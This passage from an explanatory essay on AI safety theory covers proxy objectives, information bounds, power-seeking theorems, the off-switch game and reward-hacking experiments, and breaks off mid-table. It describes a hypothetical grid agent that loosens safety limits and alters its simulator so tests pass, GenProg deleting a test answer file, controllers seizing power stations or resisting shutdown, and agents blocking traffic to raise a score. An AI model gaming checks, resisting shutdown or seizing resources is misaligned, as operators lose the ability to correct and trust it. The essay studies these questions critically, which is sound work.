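These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training produces one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call their spiked proxy "not particularly natural". The railway agent also doesn't need a better objective to be safe, because a separate interlock that never allows both trains to turn would remove the crash from the available settings.

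There is also a reassuring result for the case where the error is small everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the short proof. Let $G_H$ be the true value of a policy, $G_S$ its score, $\pi_H$ the policy that is best for people and $\pi_S$ the one that scores best. If the score is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ for any policy the system could choose, then

$$G_H(\pi_H) \le G_S(\pi_H) + \varepsilon \le G_S(\pi_S) + \varepsilon \le G_H(\pi_S) + 2\varepsilon.$$

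The system's choice is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Thin spikes break this guarantee because the error at the spike is enormous. In practice, engineers know the error only on the cases they have tested, and an optimiser may choose actions that lead outside them. A system with few available actions can reach fewer untested cases.

### Catastrophe on an electricity grid

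*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a March 2026 paper by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, estimates how much people would have to tell a system about their preferences before it could safely optimise on their behalf.

The three define catastrophe by comparing performance with two baselines. The "contemporary value", $V_0$, is the best average result from a policy chosen without any information about the world or about people's preferences. They picture a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The "primordial value", $\bar V$, is the best average result when a highly capable agent pursues a goal that contains no information about people's preferences. A robot run by such an agent would rearrange the world into something arbitrary. On a scale from −1 to 1, they expect the primordial value to be near zero and the contemporary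 value to be well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, between the two.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The utility company scores it on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, leaving the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be far less dangerous, because it would struggle to write a change the company's engineers would accept.

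Unlike Russell's controller, the agent needs to be very good only at software. It also needs permission to edit both the safety limits and the test that is supposed to catch unsafe limits, which would be strange for a utility to allow. The score also has to be crude. A blackout is itself an outage, so the plan improves the score only if a blackout is unlikely during the period being scored, or if losing the whole grid counts the same as any other outage. A company could fix either fault once it noticed. The three accept that designers can patch any single failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

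The paper's conclusion that competence creates the risk depends on the gap between the two reference values. That gap is plausible for a coding agent, whose random output does nothing. It is much less plausible for a narrow system already connected to something dangerous, because incompetence is also a danger there. Random commands to a dam's gates could flood a town, so an untrained controller would not fit the paper's description of the contemporary value as "useless but benign".

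Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, adopt a better reference point, the value when nobody deploys an agent at all. They call this the baseline value, $V^\emptyset$. At the other end is the orthogonal value, $V^\perp$, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

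$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1 - \eta)V^\emptyset.$$

A robot that knocks over a vase scores slightly below the baseline, so it is only very slightly catastrophic. An example at the other extreme is a city that a player has spent a long time building in the computer game Minecraft. Replacing every block with a random one would destroy the city, but a malicious agent would do worse by building whatever the player most detested.

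Under the new definition, an agent can be partly catastrophic without destroying anything. In a worked example on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the state of the world when the agent arrives, and 3.7 from improvements that people would go on to make. An agent that froze everything in its current state would lose the 3.7, and would therefore be catastrophic to degree 0.47. That may be the right way to classify a machine that ended human progress, but it isn't what most people mean by a catastrophe.

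Both definitions are also relative to what is at stake for the designer. If the environment is one greenhouse, the death of every plant in it counts as fully catastrophic. A theorem about catastrophe in this sense is evidence that an optimiser would ruin whatever it controls, but it can't establish that the harm would be global.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is a lower bound on information. If a capable agent's average performance is at or above the safety threshold, then, under the theorem's assumptions,

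$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big), \qquad b = \bar V + \bar\sigma/2.$$

The left side is how many bits of information the proxy $\hat r$ carries about people's true preferences $r^*$. On the right, $b$ is a baseline made up of the primordial value and half the standard deviation of the results behind it. $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two biased coins are, one landing heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $b$.

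The remaining term in the bound, $p$, concerns the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the world could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the designer considers possible.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. All outcomes are sorted into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be possible. The designer has to write the objective without knowing which one, but the agent will find out and pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group. To be reasonably safe, the designer must therefore make a safe outcome score highest in a large share of the groups, and doing this for each group takes a little information.

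Now let the safety threshold be 0.5 and the baseline term 0.01. The information needed per group is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

| Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| One in ten | 23 bits |
| Certain | 2.3 bits |

Storing 2.3 million bits takes only about 290 kilobytes, but collecting that much information about preferences is harder. A person's choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so collecting it this way would take at least 2.3 million choices. That would be expensive, but not obviously out of the question for a large company.

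The paper suggests far larger numbers for the grid agent, supposing that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome doesn't require describing it completely, and takes few bits if safe outcomes are common. For the information per group to reach a terabyte, the probability that a random outcome is safe would have to start with trillions of zeros after the decimal point. That safe outcomes are this rare is an assumption about the world, which can't be derived from the theorem.

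### Where the assumptions matter

The basic theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about any other. People's preferences clearly violate this assumption, since anyone who dislikes one blackout will also dislike another that starts ten minutes later.

The three recognise the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into known cells. The reward is the same for every outcome in a cell and independent between cells. The formula has the same form but uses the attainability of cells instead of single outcomes. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

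That argument works for small cells, such as slight variations on one history of the grid, but not for a cell as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt". A capable agent could bring that about in nearly every world, so attainability is close to 1 and the bound drops to a few bits. But the system must be able to recognise the cell, and a grid controller that measures only voltages and frequencies can't detect whether anyone has been hurt. The disagreement is therefore over whether designers can give a system broad concepts that stay accurate while it optimises against them.

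Another assumption is that people's preferences are independent of what the agent can bring about, but in engineered settings they usually aren't. Engineers design boilers and railways so that most of the states a controller can reach are acceptable, and they add interlocks to exclude many of the rest. The more of this work they have done, the less the objective has to specify.

The theorem also assumes an agent that fully knows how the world works and finds the best possible plan for its proxy. No existing system does this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which doesn't explicitly optimise an objective once in use. Measured reward hacking in large models "rarely looks like total task collapse", according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). More capable systems could come closer to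 meeting the assumption, so this gives more reason to doubt the theorem's relevance now than later.

Finally, the theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes. A designer can also score or restrict actions, for example by training a system to imitate human operators or forbidding it to edit the simulator. Imitation can't discover methods nobody knows, which is much of the appeal of a highly capable system. That limitation may be acceptable for a grid controller, since a good operator's methods are already worth having.

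### What the bound implies for small domains

The paper does not apply its bound to narrow systems. The formula suggests, however, that if a controller can bring about only a few kinds of outcome, and can do so reliably in any world the designer expects, attainability is high and a safe objective may need very little information. The 23 bits in the table equal the answers to 23 yes-or-no questions, which an engineer could supply for a heating system in an afternoon.

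A low bound doesn't prove that such a system is safe. The bound is the least information that a safe objective could contain, and an objective with far more can still be dangerous if the information is about the wrong things. At the railway junction, the agent can reliably produce all four settings, so the bound would be tiny. The agent's values are correct for three of the settings, which is more than enough to identify a safe choice, but it still picks the setting that causes the crash.

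The domain must also limit what the system can affect, since a dam controller that works with one water level can still flood a town by accident. The theorem describes an agent that knows the world thoroughly, so it is a poor guide to whether this kind of accident is likely.

### Stopping before the optimum

A capable system can be safer and more useful if it doesn't optimise fully. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls its theorem on this "Goldilocks' Law". However little information people provide about their preferences, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation will exceed the contemporary value. The only condition is that the uninformed policies the agent starts from are not always equally good in reality.

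In the proof, the agent starts with its weight spread evenly over those policies, then shifts towards the ones with higher proxy scores by multiplying each policy's weight by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, where $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. In an invented example, about 90% of a controller's possible plans are useless, with a proxy score and a true value of 0. About 10% are good, with 1 on both. One in a million exploits a loophole, with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −1.

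| Optimisation pressure ($\lambda$) | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in a million | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.14% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.64 |
| 15 | 97% | −0.94 |

Moderate optimisation pressure makes the controller very good at its job. Three times as much pressure makes it almost certain to choose the one plan in a million that does harm. Testing ten thousand randomly chosen plans would miss that plan 99% of the time.

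Developers already limit optimisation pressure by keeping a language model close to its original behaviour during further training and by stopping training early. The theorem is little help in choosing how much pressure to apply, since it proves only that a good setting exists. It also assumes a proxy made by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise. Real proxies often have systematic errors, such as a missing term for hospitals, and the proxy score keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall.

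Limiting how hard a system optimises protects people only from harmful plans that are hard to find. It is no substitute for limiting what the system can affect, which also protects them from obvious ones.

Any such limit works only while people can enforce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their remedy depends on the robot not interfering when people change its proxy, and in their model the robot always accepts the change. A separate group of theorems, about power-seeking, addresses whether a capable optimiser would accept it.

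## Would an energy optimiser seize power stations?

In one scenario, an energy optimiser takes over nuclear power stations because more generating capacity would raise its score. The scenario has no clear author, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised the reasoning behind it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a harmless goal doesn't make a system harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will develop certain "drives" unless their designers counteract them.

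His example is a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so almost any action that keeps it running scores higher by its own measure. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that such a robot would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, which he listed as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the argument about the off switch while "very smart people" still resisted it.

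Omohundro's argument is about systems that choose actions for their likely effects on the world and can model those effects, including effects on themselves, so it doesn't apply to ordinary chess programs.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the idea as a thesis about instrumental convergence. He listed five things that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

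Bostrom also qualified his argument in ways that popular versions leave out. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular computer. An agent may find that acquiring resources isn't worthwhile if it lacks the technology to do so easily, or if it is surrounded by rivals of similar power. A grid controller that tried to take a power station from a utility today would lack that technology and face such rivals.

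### Three readings of "optimise energy"

"Optimise energy" could mean using less energy, securing as much as possible, or meeting a fixed target. It becomes an objective only once somebody decides what to score. Suppose there is a 1,000-megawatt nuclear station near the controller.

| Instruction | What the score counts | What control of the station adds |
|---|---|---|
| Use less, in one building | The building's consumption, as a cost | Nothing |
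| Use less, across a region | The region's consumption, as a cost | A gain if the station stays shut and nothing replaces it |
| Secure as much as possible | Megawatts under control | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deliver 500 megawatts all winter | Success or failure | A better chance of success |

A controller that saves energy in one building has no reason to seize a power station. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a goal of using as few resources as possible among the exceptions to Omohundro's argument. That exception is less reassuring if the controller is scored on a whole region's energy use, because a blackout would then score best. The controller would have no use for the station's output, but it would gain by shutting the station down and stopping the operators from restarting it.

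The second reading is the one that fits the scenario. The controller is scored on generating capacity, so every station adds to its score, without limit. Instrumental convergence is hardly needed to explain why the controller would seize power stations. It explains why the controller would then keep the operators out and resist being turned off.

Under the third reading, a controller that can already deliver its 500 megawatts could use another station only as insurance, which could still have some value. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, with each check adding less than the one before. It would do this only if acquiring the resources had no relevant drawbacks for it, so whether a controller would take another station depends on the drawbacks of taking it.

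### What a failed seizure costs

A toy decision shows how much the price matters. Suppose that a controller with the fixed target has a 0.95 probability of meeting it by staying put. A second plant would raise the probability to 0.99. If it tries to seize the plant and fails, the operators shut it down and it achieves nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the seizure succeeds. Seizure is the better choice only if

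$$0.99p > 0.95,$$

which means that $p$ must exceed about 96%.

Now suppose the score is capacity itself, with no ceiling, and a successful seizure multiplies it by ten. Attempting a seizure then raises the expected score if $10p > 1$, so any chance of success above 10% is enough.

| Situation | Seizure pays if it succeeds more than |
|---|---|
| Fixed target, 0.95 by staying put | 96% of the time |
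| The same, with a backup generator that gives 0.98 | 99% |
| The same, but with only 0.50 by staying put | 51% |
| 0.95 by staying put, operators notice one failed attempt in ten | 70% |
| Unbounded score, multiplied by ten | 10% |

The middle rows matter most to an engineer. A controller has almost nothing to gain from a seizure when it has ample legitimate supply, but a great deal when it will probably miss its target, so an impossible target can be nearly as bad as no ceiling at all. Detection also matters, because an unnoticed failure in the fourth row leaves the controller where it started. If failures never had consequences, any chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile, as in Bostrom's paperclip case. The result also depends on how an unbounded score grows with capacity. If it rose with the square root of capacity, the 10% in the last row would become about 32%.

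In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful for an agent to have and what it will probably pursue. He rejects Bostrom's inference from the first to the second. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, if a superintelligence's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk.

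Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would face lower costs than humans do. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His answer only partly succeeds. Whether the controller minds failing does depend on its goal, but a more capable controller is less likely to fail, and so more likely to meet the 96% threshold, which doesn't change with ability.

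All of this assumes that the controller can seize power stations and can estimate $p$. A program that chooses generator settings for the next hour can't do either.

### Theorems about unknown goals

Anyone can do the arithmetic above when the score is known. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and four colleagues used a counting argument to work out what one can predict about an agent whose goal is unknown.

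A hypothetical agent can either switch off for good or stay on and then settle into any one of nine futures. If its goal assigns each of these ten outcomes a random reward between 0 and 1, there is a 90% chance that the outcome with the highest reward requires staying on.

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state $s$ by

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

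Here $R$ is a possible reward function, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$. $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. In the example, the switched-off state has a power of 0.5, the average of a single random reward, while staying on has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine such rewards.

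The theorems extend this beyond random rewards. One state has more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, after some states are relabelled. Whatever we believe about the agent's rewards, if we shuffle them among the states in every possible way, the state with more options has the greater power in at least as many shuffles as the other state does. A second theorem covers choices between two actions that lead to regions the agent can't reach any other way. The action leading to the region with more options is optimal in at least as many shuffles as the other action. These models usually represent shutdown as a state with no exits, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

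Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care about the distant future almost as much as the present will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The power-station scenario depends on this conjecture, because their theorems don't cover taking resources from others.

The theorems are also least useful for an energy optimiser whose score somebody has written down. They average over all possible goals, which ignores the differences in behaviour between the three readings of its instruction. They are more relevant to a trained system whose actual goal nobody knows.

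### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Showing that power is useful is not nearly enough for an argument for catastrophe, which has to establish that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. The theorems also define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in that sense.

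One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had 90 states in the example above, against nine futures outside, and rewards were assigned at random, the highest reward would be in Dreamland 91% of the time. The counting argument then implies that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay. So either designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

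A defender can reply that goals are usually about things like who has electricity, which differ between states outside Dreamland but not between states inside it. This seems right, but it assumes something about which goals are likely, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need so few assumptions.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled goals reveal much about real agents. He would be a robber if the values he places on helping an old lady across the street and on robbing her were swapped, but it isn't just luck that he prefers to help, since his upbringing helped shape that preference. Training likewise makes some goals much more probable than others. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly address this objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training,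 and show that under certain simplifying assumptions the agent will still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result still depends on how likely each of the remaining goals is.

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that desires are random and finds that little follows. He treats an outcome as a complete history that includes the agent's choice, so an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the work to take over the world. For any single choice between two actions, he proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more actions, random desires drawn from a normal distribution tend to favour actions that leave less to chance. He measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its possible outcomes, adding them up and taking the square root, which gives 1 for a certain outcome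 and 0.71 for a coin toss. A risky seizure leaves a lot to chance, so this bias works slightly against it.

However, a single choice is a poor test for instrumental goals, since power is useful mainly for doing better in later choices. When Gallow turns to sequences of choices, he does find a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, and another towards keeping one's desires unchanged. He finds none towards survival or acquiring resources as such. But he also proves that an agent with random desires and four available actions has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing each one, and one of the four could be seizing the power station.

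*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis against both critics. Tarsney treats a position as more powerful if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If the wider range includes everything the agent could do before, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the range has grown in every direction, an agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes is practically certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to get it. In the toy decision, the acceptable risk of failure was about 4%.

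Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will do. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the other nine perfect does better in the first position, where it is certain to avoid the terrible one. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%.

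He thinks the prediction becomes much stronger for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless the agent already has very good prospects without that power or seeking it has very serious drawbacks. In a world with many powerful actors, he expects the thesis to predict relatively little. A grid controller that seized one nuclear station, even if it got past the plant's protection systems, would still face many powerful actors.

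### Would narrow competence be enough?

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), on the Responsible Intelligent Systems project's website, raises an objection to Omohundro that applies directly to narrow systems. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves it searches, so more computing power can't make it look for ways to win outside the game. This is correct for a chess engine, since a thousand times more computing power would let it look further ahead on the same 64 squares.

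Omohundro's robot is different because it models electricity, people and itself. The objection no longer applies once designers extend a system's search to such things. It also doesn't cover accidents such as the flood below the dam.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the standard argument for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine needs general intelligence, which they take to include the ability to reflect on its goals. But it can pursue a stupid goal brilliantly with only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They contend that no single sense of the word supports both claims.

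One reply draws on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning "in general". Such skill could cover physics, politics and people without giving the agent any reason to revise its final goal. Such an agent isn't obviously contradictory, although Pinker would probably disagree. Müller and Cannon's distinction is more damaging to the idea that a narrow machine could reason this broadly, because such a machine finds means only within a frame its designers supply, such as fuel, load and transmission limits.

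Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes the requirements more precise by focusing on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. They also have what he calls strategic awareness, which means those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

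A fairly narrow system could have the first property, since superhuman hacking ability might be enough on its own. Many controllers have a little of the second, because they plan hours or days ahead. But a grid controller lacks strategic awareness, because balancing supply and demand doesn't require a model of the operators or of how they would respond to a seizure.

### Tools, services and agents

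If the danger comes from machines pursuing goals in the world, people might avoid it by building machines that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A "tool AI" would likewise calculate which action scored best, explain the result and leave the decision to its user.

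Yudkowsky replied later that year that route-finding is a poor guide to harder problems. A driver can judge a suggested route at a glance, but nobody could check a long plan for reorganising an economy that easily. A program that chose which plans to display and how to explain them would already need a good standard for what people want. In Russell's example, the climate delegates themselves release the ocean catalyst without being able to check the plan properly.

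The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition favours systems that act over advisers that wait for human approval, because waiting is slower. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from and which computations to run. Tarsney describes developers doing much of what Gwern expected. They build language models, which aren't particularly agentic on their own, into systems that make plans and carry them out.

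Drexler offered an alternative to both in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people mostly want services, such as a translation or a chip design, and that each service can have a defined task, a limited budget and an end. Even research into better AI could consist of many such services. Producing tomorrow's generating schedule is one such service. The program finishes when it delivers the schedule, and gaining a second power station next year would add nothing to its score.

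Drexler claimed only that high capability doesn't require open-ended agents, not that nobody would build them. The competitive pressure to build agents, which Gwern describes, remains the main difficulty for this view, and several bounded services could also combine into a system that pursues long-term aims. But the pressure should be weaker in a grid control room than in a trading firm, because the work is repetitive, the rules change slowly, and a utility gains little from a controller that takes up projects of its own.

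Bounding the task doesn't remove every danger, because a search for good plans can be harmful even if the system doing it has nothing like desires. The pseudonymous writer Veedrac described this idea in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). For example, a program might rank plans by the chance that a region gets through the winter without a shortage, then print the best one. The program has no stake in staying switched on, but if the best plan includes taking control of a neighbouring country's power station, anyone who carries it out automatically will attempt the seizure.

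This defeats the argument that narrow systems are safe because they have no desires. They may still be safe for another reason, which is that the program can print only plans that its search covers. If each plan is a list of generator settings, none of them contains a break-in. If the program writes plans in English and can draw on everything people have published about power stations, some plans might include one.

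### A machine that lets people switch it off

Russell's remedy is for the broader kind of machine. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes building systems whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These systems would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. An attempt to switch the machine off would then be evidence that it was about to do something people didn't want.

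Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a controller is considering sending power through an old line to save fuel. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 30 points to people and a 40% chance that it will cost them 20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 30 - 0.4 \times 20 = 10.$$

If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it proposes the plan and waits, an operator who knows the true value will approve the good plan and switch the controller off to prevent the bad one, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 30 = 18$. The off switch is worth 8 points to the controller, which therefore has a reason to leave it working. More generally, if $U$ is the unknown value of the plan, waiting is never worse than the alternatives because

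$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This answers Omohundro, since the machine's own objective gives it a reason to accept the switch. But the answer depends on the operator being right. If the operator makes the wrong decision a fraction $q$ of the time, waiting is worth $18 - 26q$, and the controller does better by going ahead once $q$ exceeds about 31%. An operator who understood little of what the controller was doing might well make that many mistakes.

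Learning also weakens the incentive to wait. When the controller is 99% sure that the plan is good, waiting is worth only 0.2 points more than acting. If the delay reduced the payoff by even one point, the controller would act immediately. Yudkowsky calls this objection "fully updated deference". He argues that a machine that has learned all it can from people no longer has a reason to defer to them. Russell can answer that by then the machine knows what people want, but this is reassuring only if what it has learned is correct.

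Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) how a programming error can undermine the scheme. The machine is uncertain only among the objectives its designers allowed it to consider. If the candidate objectives each score carbon dioxide slightly differently and none includes a term for living people, the machine can become confident of a wrong one and ignore an order to shut down.

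The remedy also requires a machine that can interpret human behaviour, which a grid controller can't do. An ordinary controller has no representation of its off switch, so it doesn't have to be designed with a reason to allow shutdown. Its operators need a breaker that they can open by hand and that the controller can't close.

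## Experiments with systems that optimise the wrong measure

Operators need a breaker only if a controller can find a harmful plan that scores well. The best evidence on how often machines find such plans comes from games, simulations and programming tests, where researchers can compare the result with what they wanted.

### A boat race and a bug fixer

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which boats race round a course. The game gives points for hitting targets but none for progress round the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the program kept the boat circling in a lagoon, where it hit the same targets each time they reappeared. The boat crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025).

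The score did not count finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a "shaping" reward, a bonus for steps towards a goal, and notes that such bonuses can change which strategy is best unless they take a particular form. In that form, if we ignore discounting, the bonus for moving from position $s$ to position $s'$ is the change in some measure of progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. A boat that goes round in a circle then gains nothing, because it loses on the way back whatever it earned on the way out. Russell, Andrew Ng and Daishi Harada proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best strategy unchanged. The fault therefore had a known fix, but someone had to notice the boat circling before applying it.

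GenProg repairs faulty software by making random variations of the code and keeping those that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes some of its results. When GenProg had to fix a sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The repaired program returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Another repaired program deleted the file of correct answers that the tests used for comparison.

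GenProg had no model of the programmer, the tests or the file. It found its exploits by blind variation and selection, which suggests that a system needs very little competence to exploit a gap if the exploit is simple and the system can make many attempts. The deleted file is the more worrying case because it was outside the program under repair. Nobody had protected it, so a very narrow system could affect slightly more than its users intended.

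### Simulated infrastructure

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt came closest to a laboratory model of an infrastructure controller in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They used four simulated environments: driving some of the cars in a stream of traffic, setting public health rules during a pandemic, choosing insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they defined a true reward and one or more proxies, then trained agents on the proxies and tracked both.

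The proxies were wrong in three ways. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Some used a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. Others measured the right thing in too small an area, such as speed near only one junction. The study is useful mainly because an engineer could plausibly make these mistakes.

In the traffic environment, cars from an on-ramp must merge into a busy highway. Less capable agents merged reasonably well. More capable ones learned to block the ramp by stopping, so that the highway ran freely while the cars behind them waited. Blocking the ramp raises the average speed. Suppose that 100 cars each have a kilometre to go, 90 on the highway and 10 on the ramp. If everyone merges, they all travel at 10 metres per second. If the ramp is blocked for an hour, the highway cars travel at 20 metres per second,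 and the average across all 100 cars is about 18.

| | Everyone merges | Ramp blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed with all 100 cars on the road | 10 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Total travel and waiting time | 10,000 s | 40,500 s |

The proxy rises by 80% while the time people lose quadruples. The agent only has to learn that stationary cars reduce speed less than merging cars do, which requires no understanding of drivers or intent to strand them.

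Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, how finely the agent could adjust its actions, how much noise there was in its observations, and how long it trained. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward fell suddenly at a certain level of capability, when the agent switched to a qualitatively different strategy. This can happen even when skill increases smoothly, because an agent that gets steadily better at both merging and blocking may change its behaviour abruptly once blocking earns more proxy reward than merging.

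These sudden drops make it risky to test a small version of a controller and then scale it up. The small version could behave well in every test without showing how a larger one would behave. Pan and his co-authors proposed detecting bad policies as anomalies by comparing them with a trusted policy, and offered several simple detectors as a starting point.

A larger network in the traffic simulator is better at controlling traffic but has no broader knowledge, so the study is good evidence that a system's skill can become harmful without any understanding of people. But true reward fell as capability grew with only five of the nine proxies, and the drop was sudden in four of those five. The other four proxies were also wrong but did not cause this decline. The nine don't represent the proxies that engineers would choose, so we can't infer much from this proportion about how often a real controller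 would go wrong.

Researchers choose which reward to treat as the "true" one. In the diabetes environment, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. Many patients would consider medical risk the better measure.

### When a good proxy stops being good

Designers use average speed as a proxy because, among ordinary human drivers, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from this kind of correlation and studies traffic, pandemic and glucose environments like those of Pan and his co-authors. It defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing "base policy", such as a standard model of human driving, produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises that score and ends up with less true reward than the base policy had.

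This definition excludes scores that were never related to the goal and agents that merely do a mediocre job. In all three environments, and in a fourth where a language model was trained on a learned score for its answers, the correlation held under the base policy and broke down once an agent optimised the proxy.

Their remedy is to penalise the agent for straying from the situations that the base policy produces. Let $\tilde\Delta$ be the agent's gain on the proxy and $\Delta$ its gain in true reward, both measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards. Then

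$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows quickly when the agent spends its time in situations that used to be rare.

To see what this guarantees, suppose the correlation is 0.8, proxy scores follow a bell curve, and the agent stays only in the best-scoring part of what used to happen anyway.

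| Part of ordinary situations the agent stays in | Gain on the proxy | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
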